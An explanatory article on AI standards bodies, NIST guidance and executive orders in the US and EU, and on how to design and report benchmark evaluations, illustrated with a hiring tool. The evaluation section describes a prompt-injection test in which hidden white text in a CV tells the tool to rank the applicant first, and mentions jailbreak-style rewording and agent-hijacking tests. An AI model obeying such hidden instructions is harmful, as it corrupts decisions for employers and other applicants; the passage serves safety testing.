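# AI standards in the United States and the European Union, and the part standards bodies play in defining safety evaluations

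## What is an AI standard, and who writes one?

An AI standard is a document, issued by a recognised body, that sets out requirements, methods or vocabulary for repeated use by people who build, test, buy or regulate artificial intelligence. Some AI standards only define terms. Others describe how to measure a system's accuracy or how a company should manage risk, and a few state how well a system must perform. Engineers have written similar standards for screw threads and electrical equipment for more than a century.

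The United States and the European Union use AI standards differently. In the United States, private organisations write most formal standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency without regulatory powers, publishes voluntary guidance on AI. The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, which states many duties in broad terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked European standards bodies to work out the technical detail. Standards matter for safety evaluation, the testing of AI systems for serious harm, because whoever writes the test method strongly influences which systems pass.

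AI standardization is young and growing. SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards, had 28 published projects in June 2024, according to NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). By July 2026 it had 44, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on standards. SC 42's European counterpart, JTC 21, had by then published 18 and was working on 35 more.

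### What counts as a standard

NIST uses the definition in a 2004 guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under that guide, a standard must rest on consensus, have the approval of a recognised body, and give rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The EU's law on standardisation, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), instead emphasises voluntary compliance, defining a standard as a technical specification from a recognised body "with which compliance is not compulsory".

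American federal agencies use a broader definition. *Circular No. A-119, Revised* (2016), an instruction to agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget, counts test methods, sampling procedures, terminology and management practices as standards. It excludes institutional codes of ethics, so the AI principles a company posts on its website do not qualify.

### Four kinds, and one hiring tool

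Suppose a recruiter uses a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Of the 600 men and 400 women who apply, 140 men and 60 women are qualified. The program shortlists 70 men and 30 women, all qualified. Different kinds of standard would be useful here in different ways.

A vocabulary standard defines terms. The basic one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, which dates from 2022; NIST wanted it extended to newer concepts such as generative models and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). The hiring tool needs a definition of "bias". One definition compares the share of each group that the tool selects. The tool is biased by that definition, because it shortlisted 11.7 per cent of the men and 7.5 per cent of the women, so a woman's chance was 0.64 times a man's. Another definition compares only qualified applicants, and the tool is fair by that definition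 because it shortlisted half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women.

A measurement standard describes how to obtain a figure and report it. ISO/IEC TS 4213, also from 2022, covers the performance of systems that sort items into classes, and Portail Qualité lists a successor in preparation that extends to recommendation tasks, which are closer to ranking. A shared method helps because two common measures can give very different results for the same tool. Everyone on the shortlist was qualified, so the tool's precision is 100 per cent, but it found only 100 of the 200 qualified applicants, so its recall is 50 per cent. A vendor who may choose the measure will advertise the precision. A good method would also include checking where the label "qualified" came from. If it records whom earlier recruiters hired, the test measures agreement with those recruiters, which may be a poor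 stand-in for ability to do the job. Evaluators call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim.

A management standard concerns the organisation. The AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, under which a company sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The maker of the hiring tool would have to consider the effects on applicants and name the people responsible for them. It could do all this conscientiously and still sell a tool with a recall of 50 per cent, because the auditor certifies the company's procedures rather than the tool's performance. NIST considers process documents of this kind especially important while the field lacks the measurements that performance standards would need.

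A performance threshold states what result is good enough. The clearest examples come from medicine. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a British introduction to the subject, mentions the accuracy at which a medical device counts as safe for use. For AI in particular, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites Recommendation F.781.2, which gives test protocols and evidence thresholds for medical software. A threshold for hiring tools might require that no group's selection rate fall below 0.8 times another's. The tool in the example would fail that rule with a ratio of 0.64, but it would pass with a ratio of 1 if the rule applied only to qualified applicants.

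Thresholds are the hardest kind of standard to write, because somebody has to decide how much harm to accept. *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024), a guide from DSIT, the British government's technology department, sorts standards for bias audits in a similar way, and includes the question "Is some bias acceptable?" under performance requirements. It also lists ISO/IEC TR 24027 there, but that document is a technical report, a format that NIST describes as overview and discussion, so a recruiter who wants a pass mark would still have to choose one.

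The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies that standards for terms and test methods, when mainly empirical, ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. This advice is sensible for units of length but works less well for AI, where the definition of bias can determine in advance whether a test will find a system biased.

DSIT and the AI Standards Hub also list interface standards as a type of standard. These let products from different makers work together and are central to telephones and networks. NIST observes that AI systems often run without shared interfaces, so AI standards have tended to follow technologies that are already coming into wider use.

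### Guidance, consensus and law

An agency issues guidance on its own authority. NIST, for example, developed its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 with companies, researchers and others, published it under its own name and offers it for voluntary use. A consensus standard comes from a body whose procedures give outsiders a part in the decision. The Office of Management and Budget requires five things of such a body: openness to interested parties, balance so that no single interest dominates, due process for objections, a route of appeal, and consensus, which it defines as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". A law comes from a legislature or a regulator it has empowered, and the state can penalise people who break it.

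The same provision can appear in guidance, a standard or a law. If NIST recommends a yearly bias test for hiring tools, an employer may decline to run it. If an ISO standard requires the test, an employer must run it to claim conformity with the standard, but making that claim is voluntary. If a city ordinance requires the test, the employer must run it or risk a fine.

Voluntary standards can become binding in several ways, and the simplest is through a contract. An employer buying the hiring tool can write a standard into the purchase agreement, and a vendor who then departs from it breaches a contract that a court will enforce. The catalogue summary for ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024), a specification on AI quality, lists contract clauses, vendor assessment and procurement among the specification's uses.

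*Circular No. A-119, Revised* requires federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to their own in both purchasing and regulation, unless the law forbids it or it would be impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must report its reasons. When a regulator incorporates a standard into a rule, even by citing only its title, companies subject to the rule must comply with the standard, although it was written for voluntary use. A judge or jury deciding whether a company took reasonable care may also consider its industry's published standards, but departing from them does not by itself decide the case.

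Little is known about how far any of this changes what companies do. Most standards bodies do not track their documents after publication, according to NIST, and those that try have little data beyond downloads and sales. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written under contract for NIST, Lane (2026) found no shared method for measuring whether standards development serves innovation or trust.

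### The bodies and their members

Many organisations that write AI standards have countries as members. An engineer from a software company may draft the text, but a national delegation votes on it. Each IEC member country has one vote, as the IEC's *Global platform* explains, and casts it through a National Committee that also selects the country's experts. The IEC's *Participation and engagement* counts 89 member countries and 78 affiliates. ISO follows the same principle and runs SC 42 jointly with the IEC.

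The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has no national delegations. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, a working group can use an individual method, in which engineers take part as individuals, or an entity method, in which organisations take part. People or organisations that have expressed interest then vote on the draft, including some that did not help write it. A draft needs at least 75 per cent approval, and the group must consider negative votes that come with comments even after a draft reaches that threshold (IEEE, 2023).

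The recitals of the European Union regulation describe two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, as based on national representation and a third, ETSI, as based on direct participation, which lets companies join as members. A 2022 amendment limited what those companies can decide by allowing only representatives of national standards bodies to accept the Commission's requests for standards and adopt the resulting standards.

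| Body | Members | Who votes on a standard |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | None; it is a US government agency | Nobody; NIST approves its own guidance |
| American National Standards Institute (ANSI) | US companies, associations, public agencies and universities | ANSI writes no standards itself; it accredits US bodies that do and casts the US vote in ISO |
| ISO | One national standards body per country | National bodies, one vote each |
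| IEC | One National Committee per country | National Committees, one vote each |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments; companies and universities can join its technical work | Governments have the final say |
| IEEE | Individual engineers; organisations can join its standards association | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project |
| European Committee for Standardization (CEN) | National standards bodies of 34 European countries | National bodies |
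| European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) | National electrotechnical committees in Europe | National committees |
| European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) | Companies, public authorities and research organisations | Members directly, except on standards that the Commission requests, where national bodies decide |

ANSI is a private organisation, and much of its work is coordination. For example, when NIST circulated a draft of its plan for AI standards, ANSI (2024) sent a joint reply on behalf of the American standards community.

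### Evaluation, benchmark, conformity assessment

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. A capability test measures the most a system can achieve. It might check whether the hiring tool can pick out qualified applicants when its makers have set it up well, or whether a general-purpose model can break into a protected computer network. A behaviour test examines what the system does in ordinary use, such as whether the hiring tool marks down applicants who took a career break, even though nobody told it to.

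In a test of safeguards, the evaluator attacks the system's protections. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the tool to rank them first, so the evaluator checks whether the tool obeys. Good results on one of these tests are weak evidence of good results on the others. A very capable tool may follow the hidden instruction, and a model that refuses every dangerous request in ordinary use may still comply when an attacker words the request cleverly.

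Some standards use the word "evaluation" more narrowly. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*, ISO/IEC 23282, a draft standard on language systems, uses it to mean measuring the quality of a system's results to judge whether the system suits its function. That includes checking the quality of a hiring system's shortlist, but not testing whether an applicant can manipulate the system with hidden white text.

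A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare systems. For example, a benchmark for hiring tools could be a thousand old job applications with an agreed list of the qualified ones. Evaluations often include benchmarks, but they can also rely on people hired to attack the system or on trials with real recruiters, both of which are harder to repeat in the same way.

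Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a developer or an outside body checks that a system meets stated requirements. The Office of Management and Budget includes in it testing, inspection, certification, a supplier's own declaration, and accreditation, which checks that the assessors are competent. Someone must set the requirements first. As DSIT puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". For example, an auditor who finds a selection ratio of 0.64 can report the number, but cannot pass or fail the tool until someone has set a limit.

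The legal effect of meeting a standard depends on where a developer sells its system. American guidance has no legal force of its own, so following NIST's framework does not by itself prove compliance with any law. In the EU, a harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request. If the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system meeting it also meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, it is then up to public authorities to disprove conformity.

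## How does the United States produce guidance on measuring AI?

NIST writes most of the federal government's guidance on measuring AI. The agency is part of the Department of Commerce and began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, which maintained the country's units of weight and length. Congress directs some of NIST's work on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, in force since January 2021, gave the agency two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

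Much of the rest comes from the president, who can direct NIST's work through executive orders. An executive order instructs government departments, and it can bind a private company only where a statute gives the president that power. Companies and citizens usually cannot enforce one. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ends with the customary clause that it creates no right enforceable against the United States.

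### Two groups inside NIST

*NIST Artificial Intelligence Update* (NIST, 2026), a March 2026 presentation to NIST's advisory committee, describes two groups that work on AI for the public. One is the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), a permanent NIST research laboratory that studies how to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy. ITL also evaluates systems that generate text, images, video and code, and drafts material for standards bodies.

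The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) focuses on the most capable models and on national security. It tests American and foreign models for skill in mathematics and software engineering, and for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology. It also tests whether an attacker can take over an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks such as answering email. CAISI leads a taskforce on these risks that includes the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security. Developers have agreed to give it access to some models before release.

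ITL and CAISI have commercial and diplomatic aims as well as scientific ones. ITL wants to position the United States to "dominate in the AI technical standards arena". CAISI's aims include spreading American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China.

The United States also produces data and test material for measuring AI. In July 2026 NIST opened AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses data unavailable elsewhere to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI (formerly CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

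### From draft to final text

NIST usually publishes a draft of its guidance, collects comments, revises the text and then issues a final version. It sometimes starts with a preliminary draft, which shows the direction of the work before the text is complete. NIST published one such preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and gave readers 45 days to comment. Two of the draft's nine authors work at NIST and seven at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government.

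The initial public draft is the first full text. On 7 August 2026 the agency released one on planning the tests of an AI system, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and allowed 60 days for comments. On 24 November CAISI followed with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on experiments that measure how much an AI system improves people's performance. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the government's new term for AI.)

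Anyone can comment on NIST's draft guidance, usually by email, and universities, companies and campaign groups regularly do. *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contains general and page-by-page remarks on a draft of the framework. NIST says it received about 400 submissions in response to a request for information on the security of AI agents. The agency's staff decide which suggestions to accept. Unlike members of a consensus standards body, commenters have no vote and no formal appeal.

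If the changes are large, NIST may publish a second public draft, as it did with NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines on preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models. The July 2024 first draft mainly addressed the companies that develop such models. After reading the comments, NIST added material for other businesses in the AI supply chain. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed this change and several others that matched the advocacy group's earlier advice, including more detail on timing across a model's life.

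The whole process commonly takes more than a year. NIST released a draft of its revised Privacy Framework in 2025 and the final text in December 2026, according to Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1*. The AI Risk Management Framework took eighteen months, from a request for information in July 2021 to the final text on 26 January 2023. NIST published a first draft in March 2022 and a second in August. It took comments on the second until 29 September and held a third workshop in October, according to Mitchell's (2022) *NIST releases latest draft of risk management framework for artificial intelligence*.

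### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 is the general document that much of NIST's other AI guidance refers to. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It lists things an organisation should do about risk under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, counts 72 items in all, with 19 under govern, 18 under map, 22 under measure and 13 under manage.

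The maker of the hiring tool from the previous section could use the framework as follows.

Govern covers the organisation. The company would find out which discrimination laws apply to its tool, decide who is responsible for the tool's mistakes, and set rules for software it buys from others. These arrangements apply to all its products, so in the framework govern applies across the other three functions.

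Map means describing the system and its setting before judging it. The company would write down what the tool is for, who will use it, what it cannot do and whom it could hurt. Those people include applicants, who never bought the tool and may not know about it. If the company finds at this stage that recruiters plan to reject people without reading their applications, it knows that someone can miss out on a job because of a wrongly low score.

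Measure means choosing and running tests for the risks found in mapping. The company would check the tool's accuracy, security and treatment of different groups. The framework calls for people who did not build the system, or independent assessors, to take part in regular assessments. It also calls for the company to record any risk it cannot or will not measure, so that no one mistakes a missing test for a good result.

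Manage means acting on the findings. The company would decide whether to sell the tool, deal with the most serious risks first, and keep a way to switch it off. It would also continue to watch for failures after the sale and tell the people affected about them.

The framework does not set a tolerance for risk. NIST left such limits to organisations, regulators and legislators because the limits depend on how a system is used and on the law. This makes the framework easy to apply to many kinds of system. However, the hiring company could record its ratio of 0.64, judge the difference acceptable and still have followed the steps, much as it could under a management standard.

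NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies through companion documents called profiles. The best known is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, commented on the profile's initial public draft in *NIST AI RMF Comments*.

### Biden's order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely. The tasks included a generative AI companion to its risk framework, a companion to its guide on secure software, procedures for red-teaming, and guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, especially those involving cyberattacks and biology. NIST also had to help prepare a plan for American work on international standards, which became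 the 2024 *Plan for Global Engagement* described earlier. The agency published several of these documents on the deadline, 26 July 2024.

Most of Biden's order was addressed to federal agencies, but one part applied to companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from developers of very powerful models. The interim threshold covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to report their training plans, security measures and the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. NIST would still have had no power to punish anyone, but its voluntary test methods would have shaped what developers had to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting, but it had not completed the rule when Biden left office.

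The AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, came from the same policy, although the order did not mention it. The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. The institute wrote the draft guidelines on misuse, tested models and set up a consortium of outside organisations to help with measurement. Its members included the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that had also sent NIST comments on the Generative AI Profile.

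### The reversal of 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, a few days later. The new order made "America's global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy (Federal Register, 2025) and gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The advisers also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The new order gave instructions to these advisers and to agencies, but placed no duty on companies.

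The stated purpose was to remove barriers to innovation and to develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months* described the review as a way to purge actions that agencies had already taken. NIST's finished guidelines did not lapse, because rescinding an order does not by itself withdraw the documents an agency wrote under it. Rescinding Biden's order did remove the instruction behind the reporting rule, and companies were never required to report regularly.

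In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to be industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. It kept the job of evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and Lutnick gave it the added job of assessing rival countries' systems, including checking them for hidden foreign influence.

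### The AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies and names NIST in over 25 of them, according to NIST. It creates no duties for AI developers.

Several of the actions concern evaluation directly. NIST is to support the science of measuring AI models, maintain evaluations related to national security, and publish guidelines to help federal agencies test their own systems. It is also to bring people together at least twice a year to share what they have learned about building evaluations. Other actions cover security standards for AI data centres and a benchmark for tools that detect deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, voices or videos).

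Two of the tasks are openly political. One is to study whether leading Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points or reflect its censorship. By March 2026 CAISI had published a report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a finding that they advance the party's narratives. The other is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

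The clearest target for those deletions in version 1.0 is a group of items under the govern function that prioritizes diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that deals with AI risk. An item under the measure function covers the environmental impact of training and running models, which is a broader subject than climate change. The Generative AI Profile covers misinformation more than version 1.0 does. A separate item under the measure function covers fairness and harmful bias, so if a revision made only the requested deletions, the hiring company would still have a reason to compare its results for men and women.

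Turning a recommendation in the plan into guidance takes time. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on how to respond when an AI system malfunctions or is attacked or misused. It attributed this work to the Action Plan. In November, sixteen months after the plan, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on what participants had said. An update to NIST's incident response guidelines was still listed as future work.

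NIST also linked older projects to the Action Plan. In its March presentation, it listed an item from the plan beside nearly every project it described, including a test of agent hijacking whose first results dated from January 2025, six months before the plan.

### "Super Intelligence" and the draft of version 2.0

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order uses "superintelligence" only as the government's new name for AI, although in the field the word usually means AI far more capable than people. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order's purpose as replacing the old term.

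The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) reported in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order requires federal departments to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in new reports, websites, letters and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and technical documents stay as they are. For now, SI covers everything that federal law already defines as AI, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The only consultation the order cited was a poll on Trump's social media account, in which 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior" intelligence.

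The order is addressed to agencies, and companies can still call their products AI. Technology executives signed a separate accord with the administration, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

By the next day, NIST had changed the title of its main AI page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*, although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In November, NIST (2026) used the new term in a draft of its well-established vocabulary of attacks on machine-learning systems. News reports in October and NIST's notice on uplift studies in November also used new initials for the centre, CAISSI.

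On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) invited public comments on a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which is to replace version 1.0. The draft changes "AI" to "SI" in the name but keeps the same four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), so a company that organised its work around version 1.0 can keep that basic structure. NIST had promised in 2023 to review the framework formally by 2028, so the revision came earlier than required. Version 1.0 remains the finished text until NIST completes the new one. During the comment period, critics can dispute how the draft handles the subjects that the Action Plan wanted removed.

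### What survived

Much of the technical work begun under Biden continued under Trump, often with a new name.

| Work | Before the change of president | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Final text, January 2023 | Draft successor, December 2026 |
| Vocabulary of attacks on machine learning | First edition, January 2024 | New draft edition, November 2026 |
| ARIA, a programme that studies AI's effects in realistic use | Began in May 2024 | Still running in March 2026 |
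| Consortium of outside organisations | Began in February 2024 | Over 290 members in March 2026; NIST planned to redesign it |
| Taskforce on national security risks | Began in November 2024 | Still running in March 2026, led by CAISI |
| AI Safety Institute | Announced in November 2023 | Became CAISI in June 2025, later CAISSI |
| Guidelines on misuse, NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft, January 2025 | Missing from NIST's March 2026 list of CAISI guidelines |
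| Developers' duty to report on powerful models | Rule proposed in September 2024 | Ended with Biden's order |

The risk framework had the strongest legal protection. It was older than Biden's order, and Congress had required NIST to develop and update it. Trump could ask for changes to the text, but abolishing the framework would have conflicted with the statute. The national security tests had no such protection, but they matched the new administration's priorities.

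The guidelines on misuse, AI 800-1, seem to have stalled. The AI Safety Institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, and on its page *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments until 15 March. In its presentation a year later, NIST listed AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 among the centre's guidelines but left out 800-1. The centre still works on some of the same dangers, for example in the chemistry benchmark and the draft on uplift studies.

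Those newer documents are mostly about how to measure a danger, while AI 800-1 also advised developers on what to do about it. As of March 2026, CAISI's next planned guidance for developers covered the security of agents and ways to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. AI 800-1 was about protecting the public, but preventing distillation mainly protects the developer's product.

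### The argument over political direction

NIST cannot decide by measurement alone whether to spend next year on bias in hiring or on biological weapons, and an elected president has a good claim to make that choice. The Trump administration gave a political reason for changing course, arguing that the right government policies would keep the United States ahead and its AI free of ideology. It also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised this policy when the White House announced the new terminology. NIST suits the policy well because it has expertise but no enforcement powers.

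People with quite different priorities have also valued NIST's work under presidential direction. The Center for AI Policy praised the agency's leadership on AI misuse and called its guidance structured and pragmatic. That guidance grew out of Biden's order, and NIST might not have written it so soon otherwise.

The main argument against the arrangement is that companies and evaluators need stable guidance. Training staff and building tests around a document takes time, and a president can redirect the agency in a day. Wiley Rein raised a limited form of this concern about the new terminology, warning of complications if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. As long as SI and AI have the same legal definition, a company can deal with this by noting that the terms are equivalent. If Congress defines SI differently, a system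 might fall under a NIST document but outside the matching international standard, or the reverse.

Political direction can also make good measurements harder to believe. CAISI reported that Chinese models were much more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American ones. The finding may well be right, but CAISI also has the job of promoting American AI, so a foreign buyer could reasonably want independent confirmation. CAISI has made that easier by publishing its improved code for hijacking tests, which lets outsiders check at least part of the method.

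Greater independence would not necessarily have made NIST stricter. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, criticized the draft Generative AI Profile, written under Biden, for taking chemical and biological dangers too lightly. NIST had relied on a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, that current models gave attackers no more help than a web search. The post objected that this finding applied only to models offered through a developer's online service. A developer can monitor such a service or shut it down, but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. This was a dispute about evidence, and NIST's experts could have made the same mistake without instruction from the White House.

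## What does the American guidance tell an evaluator to do?

According to NIST, AI evaluators often do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. In late 2025 and 2026 the agency published several documents intended to improve this and opened its own testing platform, but companies do not have to follow the documents or use the platform.

| Document or programme | Date | Subject | Status |
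|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 700-2 | November 2025 | A pilot that combined fixed questions, attacks and ordinary use | Finished report |
| NIST AI 800-2 | January 2026 | Running automated benchmarks of language models | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | February 2026 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | Finished report |
| AI Technology Evaluation | July 2026 | Tests on data that developers have not seen | Open |
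| NIST AI 200-2 | August 2026 | Planning a set of tests for any kind of AI system | Draft; comments closed in October 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | November 2026 | Experiments on how much AI helps people | Draft; comments open until February 2027 |

AI 800-2 and AI 800-3, the two documents on benchmarks, are the most useful on method. The others mostly cover what benchmarks cannot measure, such as how people behave when they use a system.

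### Defining the objective and choosing a benchmark

The draft NIST AI 800-2 covers benchmarks that a computer program grades. The grader may be a simple check for the right answer or another language model. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop AI, use it or test it for others. In the notice announcing it, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST recommended these tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledged that they do not suit every purpose.

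Suppose the hiring company from the earlier sections rebuilds its tool around a language model. The model reads an application and answers yes or no to whether the applicant meets the requirements in the job advertisement. The company wants to choose the better of two models.

The guidance tells a company to first write down why it is testing. An average score is suitable for choosing between two models. It is less useful to a company that fears a lawsuit over a single terrible mistake, because that company needs to know how bad the worst answers are. NIST treats measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, according to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, which Princeton University researchers sent to the agency in March 2026.

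Then the company should define the construct, the ability or property it wants to measure. "Good judgement about applicants" is too vague. "Agreement with two experienced recruiters on whether an application meets the listed requirements" is narrower and makes clear that the test measures agreement with recruiters, not ability to do the job.

Once the company has settled on the construct, it can look for a benchmark. A public test of reading comprehension is cheap, and others will have published scores on it, but understanding a news article is only loosely related to judging a CV. The company's own old applications would be a more direct test, although people would have to agree on the right answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft, also has evaluators check whether the questions are too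 easy or too hard to separate the models, and whether they may have been in the models' training data.

Some critics wanted NIST to go further at this stage. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and 17 other civil society groups asked the agency to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending. A hiring benchmark might contain pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant has a man's or a woman's name. The groups also wanted NIST to make civil rights principles explicit requirements in the guidance.

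### Designing and running the test

Next, the company needs a protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. It specifies which applications to include, how to word the question, what settings to use and how to score the answers. NIST gives four principles for designing a protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation.

Comparability means a difference in scores should come from the models, not from the way the company tested them. External validity means test conditions should resemble real use. If recruiters will give the tool scanned CVs with spelling mistakes, a benchmark of clean text will probably make it look better than it is. Cost control matters because every extra question and repetition costs money.

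NIST uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. It often conflicts with comparability. Suppose a company spends a week improving its prompt for one model and then gives the same prompt to a second. The second model may do badly only because the prompt wasn't tuned for it. Whether that matters depends on the objective. If the company will use one fixed prompt for years, it should test both models with that prompt. If it wants to know the most each model can do, it should tune the prompt for each, score all the answers in the same way and record the differences in treatment.

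Tuning can fit a prompt too closely to the questions the evaluator practised on. The usual remedy is to keep a separate set of questions for the final score, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Several settings can change the score, including temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and reasoning effort, which is roughly how much working the model does before it answers. The evaluator also has to decide how many times to ask each question, which NIST presents as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft also discusses sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator changes something, such as the wording of the prompt, to see how far the score moves. If "Does this person qualify?" gives 70 per cent and "Is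 this person qualified?" gives 62, the company has found an important difference that it would have missed by testing only one wording.

The remaining practices in this part of the draft cover writing the code, running the test, tracking results and finding bugs. Sensible evaluators start with a few questions, because finding a bug after 20 answers wastes less work than finding it after 20,000. They also record the exact version of the model and keep its full answers as well as the scores. For example, a grading program that accepts only the word "Yes" will reject "Yes, she has the required licence", making the model's accuracy seem too low. Evaluators need to read the answers to find the error.

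### Analysing and reporting the results

The draft explains that a benchmark score depends partly on chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time and a different selection of questions would have given a different score. NIST wants evaluators to estimate the resulting uncertainty and publish it with the score. It also warns that the calculation may leave out other causes of variation, including the format of the prompt.

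The evaluator should then share enough detail for others to check the work. NIST suggests considering results for each question as well as the overall score, and it describes publishing transcripts (the full record of what a model received and produced) as an emerging practice. The hiring company would have difficulty publishing transcripts because they would contain real people's applications. It could publish the score for each application without the text, or replace the applications with invented ones and accept a less realistic test.

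Finally, the company should limit its claims to what it tested. Its results can support "The second model answered 73 per cent of questions about 100 of our 2025 applications correctly, using this prompt", but not "The second model is better at recruitment", which also covers other employers, other jobs and tasks that the benchmark didn't include.

NIST accepted comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and said it did not plan to publish them. No final version seems to have appeared. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the January draft.

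### Two meanings of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two things that evaluators commonly call accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions from which those questions might have come.

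If the hiring company only wants to know how the model handles the 100 old applications in its benchmark, it needs benchmark accuracy. More likely it wants to know how the model will handle next year's applications, which calls for generalised accuracy. The best estimate of each can be the same, such as 70 per cent, but the estimate of generalised accuracy is less certain because the 100 applications may be unusually easy or hard.

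Suppose the company asks the first model about each of the 100 applications 10 times, collecting 1,000 answers. The model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time on half of the applications and 50 per cent of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 70 per cent.

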